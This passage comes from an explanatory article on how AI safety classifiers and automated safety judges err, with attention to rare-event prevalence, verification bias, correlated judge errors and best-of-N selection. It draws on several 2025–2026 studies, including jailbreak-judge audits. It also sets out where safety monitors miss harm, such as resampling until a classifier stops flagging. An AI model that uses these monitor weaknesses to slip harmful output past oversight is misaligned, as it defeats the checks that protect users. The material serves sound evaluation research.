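| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users for suicide counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two user shares to 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users.

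OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis that might change materially, and warned that small differences in measurement can have a large effect when events are this rare. It also said that its system has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. But it did not publish the system's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it had corrected the shares for classifier error. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, reports how language-model graders scored ChatGPT's replies but gives no method for estimating how many users show signs of distress.

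If 0.07% is an uncorrected flag rate, very different true rates could produce it. The next table applies the Rogan-Gladen correction with invented error rates.

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | True share of users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.23% | 1.9 million |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.10% | 800,000 |
| 0.70 | 0.035% | 0.05% | 400,000 |
| 0.70 | 0.06% | 0.014% | 110,000 |

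In the last row, the system's specificity is 99.94%, yet most of the people it flags show no real signs of psychosis or mania.

False alarms can distort a count of users more than a count of messages, because a person in crisis may send many flagged messages but counts only once, while false alarms tend to fall on different people. Suppose one flagged message is enough to count a user, and the system wrongly flags one message in 100,000. Among people who send 30 messages a week, it would wrongly count about 0.03% of users, nearly half the reported share.

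OpenAI also reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable. This figure does not measure how reliably people can tell that a user is in distress. If the clinicians called half the responses desirable, that agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54, which is moderate.

Later publications did not fill the gap. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new estimate of how many show warning signs. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a test of how well AI models respond in mental-health conversations. Emergencies make up 28.3% of the test's 1,215 synthetic conversations, but according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, its developers warn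 that the mix of topics doesn't reflect how often each topic comes up in ChatGPT.

Even published error rates may be too imprecise for events this rare. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 mental-health conversations among the 5,000 health conversations in HealthBench, and reported a sensitivity of 0.980 and a specificity of 1.000 against human review. A check of 100 conversations, 49 of them negative, could produce these figures with one miss and no false alarms. That result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%, which is more than 80 times the share of users that OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania.

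OpenAI could estimate the number of false alarms with less work by having clinicians review a random sample of the 0.07% of users who were flagged. If they reviewed 1,000 and confirmed half, the confirmed share would be 0.035% of all users, with a margin of error of only about 0.002 percentage points.

Missed cases are much harder to count. If clinicians reviewed 3,000 random users whom the system had not flagged and found no signs of crisis, up to 0.1% of unflagged users could still be in crisis, which is more than the entire reported share. Sorting users into bands by score would let clinicians focus on the people most likely to have been missed. But reaching the top 0.1% means halving the users by score ten times, and clinicians would still have to review enough users in each lower band to show that it contains almost no cases.

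## Which items people labelled, and where the error rates stop holding

A sensitivity of 0.70 describes a classifier's performance on the items that people labelled. The Rogan-Gladen correction applies that figure to unlabelled items, which is sound only if the classifier has the same error rates on them. Distribution shift, a difference between the labelled items and the items in use, changes those rates in some cases but not others.

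### A different mix or different items

In label shift, categories become more or less common, but the items within each category look the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of medical diagnosis. During an epidemic, more patients have a disease, but the disease still causes the same symptoms. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same under label shift because each is calculated within a single category. Precision, kappa and calibrated probabilities change because they depend on how common each category is.

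The mix of items within a category can also change. Suppose 75 of the 100 harmful replies in the invented table are blatant and 25 are subtle, and the classifier flags 64 of the blatant ones and 6 of the subtle ones. After safety training, 10% of the model's replies are still harmful, but three quarters of them are now subtle. Sensitivity falls from 0.70 to 0.39, and the flag rate falls from 14.2% to 11.1%. The flag rate would have fallen to the same figure if sensitivity had stayed at 0.70 and the share of harmful replies had halved. The Rogan-Gladen correction still uses a sensitivity of 0.70, so it gives an estimate of only 5% harmful replies.

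The flag rate is seldom enough to tell which change has happened. If only the mix changes, the invented classifier's flag rate must stay between 8%, when nothing is harmful, and 70%, when everything is. A rate of 5% would therefore show that the items themselves had changed, but a rate of 11.1% fits either explanation, so someone has to label new replies to find out.

*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) separates three kinds of change, which affect different quantities.

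| Change | Example | Sensitivity and specificity | Chance that an item with given features is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Harm becomes rarer but looks the same | Stay the same | Changes |
| Covariate shift | Users raise new topics, but any given text is as likely to be harmful as before | Usually change | Stays the same |
| Concept shift | Harm is as common as before but subtler, or a new rule changes what counts as harmful | Usually change | Usually changes |

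Covariate shift can make calibrated probabilities inaccurate because a score reduces all the features of a text to one number. Texts with the same score can differ in how likely they are to be harmful, so the probability attached to that score may change when some of those texts become more common.

The mix and the items often change together. Medical researchers call the result the spectrum effect. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016), a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare. Hospital patients, for instance, tend to have more advanced disease than people found through screening, and advanced disease is easier to detect. Similarly, a safety classifier that did well on prompts written to provoke blatant harm may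 miss more of the harm in ordinary traffic.

### Bird detectors in four countries

*Large-scale avian vocalization detection delivers reliable global biodiversity insights* tested BirdNET on recordings from Norway, Taiwan, Costa Rica and Brazil. The researchers kept only detections with scores above 0.80 and species with more than 50 such detections, which left 136 species. An expert listened to 50 random detections of each species in each country, which took 20 to 30 minutes per species. The researchers then looked for the lowest threshold at which 90% of the detections were correct.

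In the study, 43 of 57 species in Norway, 33 of 51 in Taiwan, all 19 in Costa Rica and 14 of 16 in Brazil reached over 90% precision. The reported total is 109 of 136 species, but the country figures add up to 109 of 143 because seven species occurred in two countries and are counted twice.

Precision was consistent between countries for five of those seven species, including the barn swallow and the Eurasian curlew in Norway and Taiwan. For the common sandpiper and the Eurasian woodcock, it was 100% in Norway but 7% and 0%, respectively, in Taiwan. Someone who checked these two species only in Norway and then relied on the classifier in Taiwan would have collected mostly false records of them.

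The study suggests several possible causes, including regional dialects, different microphones, background noise and different experts. Rarity could also contribute, because precision falls as real calls become rarer. If BirdNET's error rates were the same in both countries, the odds of a real call would have to be about 250 times lower in Taiwan for precision to fall from 95% to 7%, which is possible for a bird that seldom calls there. The checks measured only precision, so they cannot show whether it fell because real calls were rarer or because the recordings sounded different. A local check is necessary in either case.

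Fifty detections are enough to show that the classifier has very low precision for a species, such as 7%, but not to confirm that its precision is 90%. If 45 of the 50 are correct, the 95% interval runs from 79% to 96%. The researchers also used the same detections to choose each threshold and to measure precision, so some species probably reached the target by luck.

### Checking only the flagged items

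The experts heard only clips in which BirdNET had reported a bird, and the study describes measuring sensitivity as intractable with so much audio. Calculating sensitivity from flagged items alone produces what Begg and Greenes in 1983 called verification bias.

Suppose people check all 142 flagged replies in the invented table and none of the others. They find 70 harmful replies, all of them flagged, so sensitivity appears to be 100%. The 72 harmless replies are also all flagged, so specificity appears to be zero. Suppose they also check a random tenth of the 858 unflagged replies and find 3 harmful and 83 harmless ones. Pooling all the checked replies gives a sensitivity of 70/73, or 96%, and a specificity of 83/155, or 54%. The true figures are 70% and 92%. Precision is correct in both cases, at 49%, because it depends only on flagged replies.

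The correction scales up what people found among the unflagged items:

missed positives = number of unflagged items × share of checked unflagged items that are positive

sensitivity = flagged positives / (flagged positives + missed positives)

Here the estimate is 858 × 3/86, or about 30 missed replies, which gives a sensitivity of 70/100. In general, each checked item is weighted by one divided by its probability of selection. Every flagged reply was checked, so each counts once, while an unflagged reply had a one-in-ten chance of being checked, so each one checked counts ten times.

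This weighting removes the bias but leaves a wide margin of error. The estimate would have been 0.88 if people had found one harmful reply among the 86 instead of three, and 0.58 if they had found five. In a large collection with the same rates, people would have to check about 1,900 unflagged replies to get a margin of 5 percentage points either way.

Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*. They had reviewed the charts of 3,336 breast cancer patients and knew that an algorithm's sensitivity, the share of recurrences within three years that it detected, was 63%. They then repeated a partial check 500 times, each time using all the flagged patients and 125 random unflagged ones. The sensitivity estimates averaged 66%, but the middle 95% ranged from 45% to 87%. The algorithm had missed about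 40 recurrences among some 2,370 unflagged patients, so a sample of 125 contained only about two of them on average.

Tang and colleagues also tried sampling more heavily from unflagged patients with higher risk scores. In simulations, this reduced the error by about 4% when the scores strongly predicted which patients were missed cases. It did not consistently help on the real records.

The correction requires that items be chosen for labelling at random, with known probabilities. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) describes a study of a heart scan in 487 patients with chest pain. Doctors checked the diagnosis with an X-ray of the arteries in 50 of the 80 patients with a positive scan but only 28 of the 407 with a negative one. Among the patients they checked, the scan's sensitivity was 74%. However, 15 of the 28 checked patients with negative scans had the disease. At that rate, the scan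 would have missed 218 cases among all 407, so weighting reduces the sensitivity to 24%.

But the doctors had not chosen those 28 patients at random. If they picked patients with other worrying signs, the disease was rarer among the rest and the scan's sensitivity was higher than 24%. Without any assumption about the unchecked patients, the sensitivity could be from 10% to 83%.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used weighted sampling to check AI scanners. These are language models that read records of AI agents taking a test and flag faults in the test, such as an answer left where the agent can find it. People aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records from each benchmark. GPT-5.4's sensitivity was 0.70 for leaked answers (95% interval 0.58 to 0.84) and 0.74 for broken tools (0.42 to 1.00).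 The reviewers could see the scanners' output, which may have biased their labels towards it.

The scanners also did much better on some benchmarks than on others. They flagged nearly every record from a cybersecurity benchmark for leaked answers, probably because searching for hidden information is part of that test. An error rate averaged over several benchmarks would therefore be a poor guide to the error rate on a new one.

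### An audit of safety judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that safety judges perform only slightly better than chance when people deliberately try to make AI models misbehave. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, from a small Gemma model to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used five prompting methods, including direct requests and automated rewording or repetition. They collected 6,642 human labels and compared them with the verdicts of four safety judges.

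Most comparisons used a subset of 2,746 replies, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Average accuracy was below 60% and varied with the model that wrote the replies. On direct requests, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

A better threshold would not have solved the problem. AUROC measures how well a judge's scores rank harmful replies above harmless ones, with 0.50 being chance. For one judge, JailJudge, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 on replies from Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the prompting method.

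But the labelled replies were not a random sample. A fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had first scored every reply, and annotators saw only those it had flagged. The researchers chose this approach because most attempts fail, and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up their budget. People called 1,437 of the 6,642 replies harmful, which is 22%. (The paper's text swaps the two percentages and gives 78% for the harmful replies.)

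An invented example shows how much such a filter can matter. Suppose a filter and a judge both process 11,000 replies, of which 1,000 are harmful. The filter flags 900 harmful replies and 1,000 harmless ones. The judge flags 900 harmful replies and 1,200 harmless ones, 600 of which the filter also flagged.

| | All replies | Replies flagged by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies that the judge flags | 900 of 1,000 | 810 of 900 |
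| Harmless replies that the judge flags | 1,200 of 10,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.89 | 0.65 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and it equals ordinary accuracy on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The judge's balanced accuracy falls from 0.89 on all replies to 0.65 on the filtered replies only because the filter and the judge share false alarms. If their false alarms were unrelated, the judge would flag only 120 of the 1,000 harmless replies, and its balanced accuracy would stay at 0.89. If they shared 900 false alarms, its balanced accuracy would be 0.50 on the filtered replies and still 0.89 on all replies.

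The filter removes easy cases, such as plain refusals, and the harmless replies that remain are ones StrongREJECT wrongly flagged. This also lowers AUROC, much as visiting only good habitat lowers the correlation between detections and bird counts. A classifier can therefore score near chance on replies flagged by StrongREJECT and still have good accuracy on all replies.

Human annotators scored replies from 1, an outright refusal, to 5, full compliance, and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. The score measured compliance, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. A judge designed to flag only text that would help someone cause harm would disagree with these labels even if it applied its own definition perfectly.

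In the audit, people found 78% of the flagged replies they read to be harmless, which is strong evidence that StrongREJECT's flags are unreliable in this setting. This matters to researchers who count every flag as a successful attack. The paper corrects such success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, which removes false alarms but does not add back the harmful replies the judge missed.

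The audit does not establish how accurate the four judges are on all replies. Labelling a few hundred random replies that StrongREJECT did not flag would have been enough to estimate the judges' specificity. Estimating their sensitivity would have taken many more labels, because few of those replies are harmful.

### Judges that fail together

The audit also found that the judges tended to be wrong about the same replies. On replies that the other three judges all got wrong, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%, and another's from 59% to 30%.

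A shared tendency to flag too much could explain most of this. Suppose four programs each flag a random 80% of a balanced sample. Each is right half the time. But when three of them are wrong about a reply, the reply is almost certainly harmless, so the fourth is right only 21% of the time. More convincing evidence comes from individual requests on which the judges nearly all agreed with each other but consistently disagreed with people.

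Shared errors make a panel of judges less informative than it looks. A common measure is

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

where n is the number of judges on the panel. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, on choosing the better of two replies. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so the ten judges gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

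More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At an error rate of 8%, when one judge is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time. The three together are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their average accuracy was 71% and their majority vote was right 68% of the time, so voting did not help.

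In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges on a panel were wrong about 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Some of these unanimous errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, since a wrong label makes every accurate judge appear wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the reference labels hardly affected the correlation among their ten weaker judges. The correlation among accurate judges is more sensitive to wrong labels because these judges make few errors of their own. If 5% of the reference labels were wrong and each judge independently made mistakes on another 3.3% of items, the judges would appear to be 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.56. Rereading the items on which every judge disagrees with the reference would show whether the judges or the labels are wrong.

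A judge can also share errors with the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. The effect tended to be larger for models from the judge's own provider or family.

### Choosing the output with the highest score

Developers often use a judge to choose between outputs. A program may generate several replies to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Someone testing a model's safeguards may try a request many times and report the reply that a judge rates most harmful. A reply can rank first because it deserves to or because the judge overrates it, so the judge's errors are more common among the chosen replies than among ordinary ones. Agreement measured on ordinary replies therefore overstates the judge's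 reliability on the chosen ones.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the best-scoring candidate's score exceeds its true value. If quality and errors follow normal distributions and each candidate's error is independent,

overstatement = (1 − reliability) × standard deviation of scores × expected maximum

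where the expected maximum is the average value of the largest of that many random draws from a standard normal distribution. Suppose a judge's scores correlate with true quality at 0.5, so reliability is 0.25, and have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Number of candidates | Winner's score above average | Real gain | Judge's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 4.7 | 14.0 |
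| 100 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 18.8 |

Choosing by score still beats choosing at random, but three quarters of the winner's apparent advantage is error. Choosing test questions has the same problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, which raised their average accuracy from 57% to 70%. The paper uses the same labels to pick the requests and to measure accuracy, so some of that increase probably comes from luck.

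With yes-or-no verdicts, false alarms accumulate as the number of attempts grows. The invented classifier wrongly flags 8% of harmless replies. If a model refuses a request 50 times and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.92⁵⁰, or over 98%. One prompting method in the audit made up to 10,000 attempts per request. If all 10,000 replies were harmless, even a judge with a specificity of 0.999 would wrongly flag about ten. In one of the paper's comparisons, this method had the highest success rate according to the judge and the lowest after the correction for precision.

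Selecting for safety has a similar limit. If a company regenerates each reply until the invented classifier stops flagging it, 3.5% of the accepted replies will still be harmful (30 of 858), no matter how many attempts the company allows. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that when models rewrite programs until they pass automated tests, more attempts likewise cannot reduce the chance that a wrong program passes. Weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed, and when wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

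A model's scores can correlate moderately with reference scores and still be a poor guide to which reply is best. In Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the highest-scoring reply achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. GPT-5 was fairly good at recognising prompts whose replies were all good or all poor, but this does not help to choose between replies to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and differences between replies to the same prompt accounted for only about an eighth of the overall correlation.

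GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so it gave the same score to both replies in two thirds of the pairs it could have separated. It achieved 61% of the possible improvement when Landesberg asked it to compare two replies directly, and 21% when it scored the same replies separately. This advantage did not always hold when there were four replies to choose from.

The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of the outputs the judge chose. A second judge is cheaper, but it may repeat the first judge's mistakes. If the two judges' errors are as closely related as those of the three leading models were, the second judge would confirm about 60% of the first judge's mistakes.

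## Comparing AI models with an automated safety judge

Laboratories often use an automated judge to find out which of two AI models gives more harmful replies, or whether safety training has improved a model. The judge labels both sets of replies, and the laboratory compares the share of each set flagged as harmful. The reliability of this comparison depends on whether the judge makes errors at the same rate on both sets.

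### Equal and unequal errors

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, its errors shrink the difference between them, just as they shrink the apparent effect of safety training on one model:

difference in flag rates = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × difference in true rates

With the invented classifier, the 5-point gap between true rates of 15% and 10% becomes a 3.1-point gap in flag rates. The less safe model still has the higher flag rate, but for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the laboratory would need about 2,200 replies from each model instead of 680.

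If the judge's error rates differ between models, two equally harmful models can appear different. Suppose two models each produce 10% harmful replies and the judge's sensitivity is 0.70 on both, but its false-alarm rate is 8% on the first and 3% on the second. The judge will then flag 14.2% of the first model's replies and 9.7% of the second's.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, as a share of all replies | 10% | 10% |
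| Correct flags | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| False alarms | 7.2% | 2.7% |
| Flag rate | 14.2% | 9.7% |

The first model appears nearly one and a half times as harmful as the second. With 1,000 replies from each, the difference would be statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.002), and more replies would only make it look more certain. The judge can also rank the models in the wrong order. If 8% of the first model's replies and 12% of the second's were harmful, the judge would flag 13.0% and 11.0%, respectively.

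When harm is rare, a difference in false-alarm rates matters most. At a true rate of 10%, a five-point difference in false-alarm rates adds 4.5 points to the gap between the models, while a five-point difference in sensitivity adds half a point. In tests where most replies are harmful, a difference in sensitivity matters more.

Such differences are likely, because models write differently. One model may refuse in a single sentence, while another also explains the danger at length, which gives the judge more text to mistake for harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that the judges' accuracy depended on which model wrote the replies. A single agreement figure for all models doesn't show these differences, and neither do the tests for replacing a human annotator when researchers run them on pooled replies.

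### Measuring the errors for each model

To check whether the judge's error rates differ between models, people have to label a random sample of each model's replies. The laboratory then calculates the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate for each model, with confidence intervals.

Small samples are rarely enough to show whether the judge's false-alarm rate is the same for both models. If people label 100 replies from each model as harmless, and the judge flagged 8 from one model and 3 from the other, the false-alarm rates differ by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 6.3 points. That result is consistent with equal rates, but also with a difference large enough to explain the whole 4.5-point gap in flag rates. Detecting a true difference between 8% and 3% with 80% probability takes about 320 harmless replies from each model. A laboratory that finds no significant difference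 in a smaller sample has not shown that the rates are equal.

### Correcting the comparison with a random subsample

Social scientists have the same problem when they use automated labels in a regression, for example to test whether one political party's speeches are more hostile than another's. In 2023 Naoki Egami and colleagues showed that such a regression can be substantially biased even when 80% to 90% of the labels are right, because the errors may be related to the variables the researcher is studying. They published a remedy called design-based supervised learning.

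Applied to AI models, the method has four steps.

1. The researcher picks replies at random for people to label and records each reply's probability of being picked.
2. Using the labelled replies, the researcher fits a model that predicts the human label from the judge's label and other features, such as which AI model wrote the reply. The prediction for each reply comes from a model fitted on other replies.
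3. Every reply gets a corrected label. For an unlabelled reply this is the prediction. For a labelled one it is the prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of being picked.
4. The researcher runs the regression on the corrected labels.

Suppose the prediction is the judge's label, and the judge has wrongly flagged ten harmless replies. People label one in ten replies, so they label one of these. The nine unlabelled replies keep the value 1, and the labelled one gets 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1 = −9. The ten values add up to zero, which is the correct number of harmful replies, although −9 has no meaning as a value for a single reply.

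If the regression's only variable is the identity of the AI model, the method amounts to applying prediction-powered inference to each model separately. In the example above, it would lower the first model's rate by 4.2 percentage points on average and raise the second's by 0.3, giving 10% for both. The regression can also include other variables, such as the topic of the prompt.

The method requires only that outputs be selected for human labeling at random, with known probabilities. It works even if the judge is inaccurate or makes more errors on one model than the other. It is less useful for detecting small differences. With 500 human labels per model and unlimited automated labels, the margin of error for the difference between the two models is about 3 points, compared with 3.7 using the human labels alone.

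### Eight judges on the same replies

The choice of judge can change a reported rate far more than the choice of model does. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight language models judge the same 1,800 replies to harmful requests, 900 from Qwen2.5-7B and 900 from Gemma 3 12B. Every judge used the same written rubric with four categories: refusing, evading the request without giving actionable harmful detail, complying, and gibberish. The reference label was the majority of three verdicts from one of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

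| Judge | Qwen2.5 replies labelled "comply" | Gemma 3 replies labelled "comply" | Gap in points | Agreement with the reference on Gemma 3 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1.0 | 78.0% | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.8 | 73.7% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 5.7% | 1.4 | 83.2% | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% | 4.8 | 87.0% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 16.9% | 14.2% | 2.7 | – | – |
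| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% | 2.1 | 84.4% | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% | 4.8 | 87.7% | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% | 6.6 | 87.3% | 0.74 |

Llama 3.1 8B never labelled any of Gemma 3's replies "comply". Of the 128 replies labelled compliant in the reference, it labelled 96 as evasive and 32 as refusals. It still agreed with the reference on 78.0% of replies, because most were refusals. Labelling every reply "refuse" would have given 71.6% agreement. Its kappa of 0.45 counts as moderate, but a developer who relied on this judge would report that Gemma 3 never complied with a harmful request.

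Bin Safi attributes the problem partly to the rubric, which mentions fiction, role-play and general overviews in its definition of evasion, although judges are instructed to go by substance and not form. In the group with fictional framing, 26 Qwen2.5 replies were compliant according to the reference. The Llama 8B and Gemma 9B judges labelled none of them compliant, while gpt-oss-20b labelled all of them compliant. The rubric is a plausible explanation, but testing it would require changing the judges' prompt. Model size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because gpt-oss-20b reported slightly more compliance than the much larger gpt-oss-120b.

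Qwen2.5 had a higher compliance rate than Gemma 3 under all eight judges, even though the rate for Qwen2.5 varied 25-fold between judges. The gap between the two models ranged from 0.8 to 6.6 points.

Some of that range arises because a judge can miss more compliant replies from one model than from another. Llama 3.3 70B recognised 61% of the Qwen2.5 replies that the reference called compliant (92 of 152) but only 47% of the Gemma 3 ones (60 of 128), a larger difference than chance would usually produce. If it had recognised 61% for both models, its gap between them would have fallen from 4.8 points to 2.8, almost the same as the reference's.

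Random errors mattered far less. The reference judge scored each Qwen2.5 reply three times, and its verdicts were inconsistent for 12.1% of the replies. But the compliance rate in each round was between 16.6% and 17.0%, because the changes mostly cancelled out.

Changing the labelling rules can affect results as much as changing the judge. After Claude Opus 5 had labelled the Qwen2.5 replies, Bin Safi made three further decisions, including how to count a reply that answers the opposite question, such as how to protect card data instead of how to steal it. The share of replies that Claude Opus 5 did not count as refusals rose from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the share it counted as compliant barely changed. Two studies that use the same judge but treat such cases differently could therefore report very different refusal rates for the same model.

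### Counting the labels in each category

Bin Safi proposes printing how many replies each judge put in each category, a check that needs no human labels. Llama 3.1 8B labeled 720 of Gemma 3's replies as refusals, 180 as evasions and none as compliance. Even without a second judge's counts, that is a reason to read some of the evasive replies.

When several judges have labelled the same replies, a formal rule can pick out neglected categories.

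1. The researcher excludes any judge that agrees with the reference no more often than a program that always gives the reference's most common label.
2. For each category, the researcher finds the second-highest count among the remaining judges. Using the second-highest prevents one judge that overuses a category from setting the standard.
3. The rule flags a judge that used the category at most a third as often. It applies only to categories that another judge gave to at least 10% of replies.

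On the Gemma 3 replies, the second-highest "comply" count was 164, so the cut-off was about 55. The rule flagged three judges, Llama 3.1 8B (0), Gemma 2 9B (8) and Qwen3 8B (51), and passed Llama 3.3 70B (67). It flagged the same three on the Qwen2.5 replies and on another 900 replies to new requests.

On 900 replies from Phi-4-mini, the rule could not apply because no judge labelled more than 8.6% of them compliant. The same three small judges still identified only 2, 5 and 10 of the 41 replies the reference labelled compliant. The check can therefore fail when harm is rare. It also cannot detect when every judge underuses a category, or when a judge uses a category often enough but for the wrong replies.

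The reference judge is a model, so agreement with it isn't the same as accuracy. Four volunteers labelled 188 replies, sampled more heavily from the rarer categories. After weighting, the compliance rate based on human labels was 27.1% for Qwen2.5 (95% interval 22.0% to 32.2%) and 28.2% for Gemma 3 (18.8% to 40.8%). The reference judge's rates on the same samples were 16.5% and 14.9%. The main annotator found that 13 of 39 Qwen2.5 replies the reference judge had labelled evasive gave the person what they had asked for.

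Part of this gap comes from the instructions. The volunteers counted a reply as compliant if it delivered what the person wanted, even if it was brief or the information was common knowledge, while the judges' rubric required actionable and specific detail. The human figures still make a true rate near zero very unlikely, so they support the main finding about the small judges. But they don't confirm which of the two models complies more often. The volunteers found slightly more compliance from Gemma 3, but the margin of error on the difference was roughly 12 points, so the order could be wrong even if eight judges agree on it.

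### Four validation reports

Many safety studies have people check their judge, but few of these checks show whether the judge's errors differ between the models or conditions being compared. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence for AI models that accept spoken requests. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of harmful conversations for testing models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), produced for the research organisation FAR.AI, compares the safeguards of commercial models. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tests judges that assess replies to users with symptoms of psychosis.

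| Report | Replies checked | Labelled by | Agreement with people | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 500 from five models, with and without the defence | Annotators who did not know the model, the condition or the judge's label | 90.8%, kappa 0.81 | 43 of 314 (13.7%) | 3 of 186 (1.6%) |
| Song and colleagues, Llama Guard as judge | A subsample for each of five models | Human evaluators | 77% to 93%, kappa 0.12 to 0.83 | 0% to 60% | 9% to 24% |
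| Song and colleagues, GPT model as judge | The same | The same | 13% to 91%, kappa 0.00 to 0.74 | 0% to 18% | 8% to 96% |
| Timm and colleagues | 600 from four models | Five members of FAR.AI's own team | 89.0% | 8 of 354 (2.3%) | 58 of 246 (23.6%) |
| Reese and colleagues | 64 from four models, with seven yes-or-no questions each | Two raters without clinical training | Kappa 0.56 to 0.75, depending on the judge | – | – |

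### A judge that reverses the order of the models

Song and colleagues published agreement, kappa and the false-alarm rate for each model. All their figures fit a sample of 149 replies per model, so the other counts, including the misses in the table above, can be calculated.

| Model that wrote the replies | Harmful according to people | Harmful according to Llama Guard | Harmful according to the GPT judge | Harmful replies the GPT judge missed |
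|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 94% | 80% | 9% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93% | 72% | 87% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 90% | 79% | 3% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 66% | 19% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 58% | 66% | 11% |

The GPT judge rated DeepSeek's model by far the safest of the five, but people labeled nine in ten of that model's replies harmful, a higher share than for Gemini. The judge flagged most of the harmful replies from Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini but almost none of those from DeepSeek, so the ranking mainly reflects how many harmful replies the judge missed from each model.

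Llama Guard put the models in nearly the same order as people did, because its sensitivity was between 76% and 91% on all five. Its kappa on Qwen3 was only 0.12, but even a fairly good judge has a low kappa when 94% of the replies are harmful, as they were here. The error rates are therefore a better guide than kappa for this comparison. Song and colleagues describe Llama Guard as a conservative judge that flags many harmless answers. For DeepSeek, that conclusion is based on 9 false alarms among only 15 harmless replies, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 80%.

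The labelled sample can't be used to correct the rates for the whole collection. On the full set of conversations, the GPT judge flagged 27% of DeepSeek's first attempts, compared with 3% in the sample. Either the sample was unrepresentative or the judge was different. (The paper names GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one place and GPT-4.1-mini in another.)

Song and colleagues mainly wanted to compare their collection with four earlier ones, not to rank models. After finding that their automated judge agreed poorly with people, they added two more judges, and their collection still produced the highest rates of harmful replies for most models. This is somewhat reassuring, but judges can make similar errors and may detect harm more easily in some collections than in others.

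### When one-sided errors are conservative

The judge in *SARSteer* made 43 false alarms and missed only three harmful replies. The miss rate should be calculated from the 186 replies that people called unsafe, which gives 1.6% (95% interval 0.6% to 4.6%). Lin and colleagues report it as 3 out of 500. In all 43 false alarms, the model had clearly refused and then added harmless material on the same subject, such as prevention advice.

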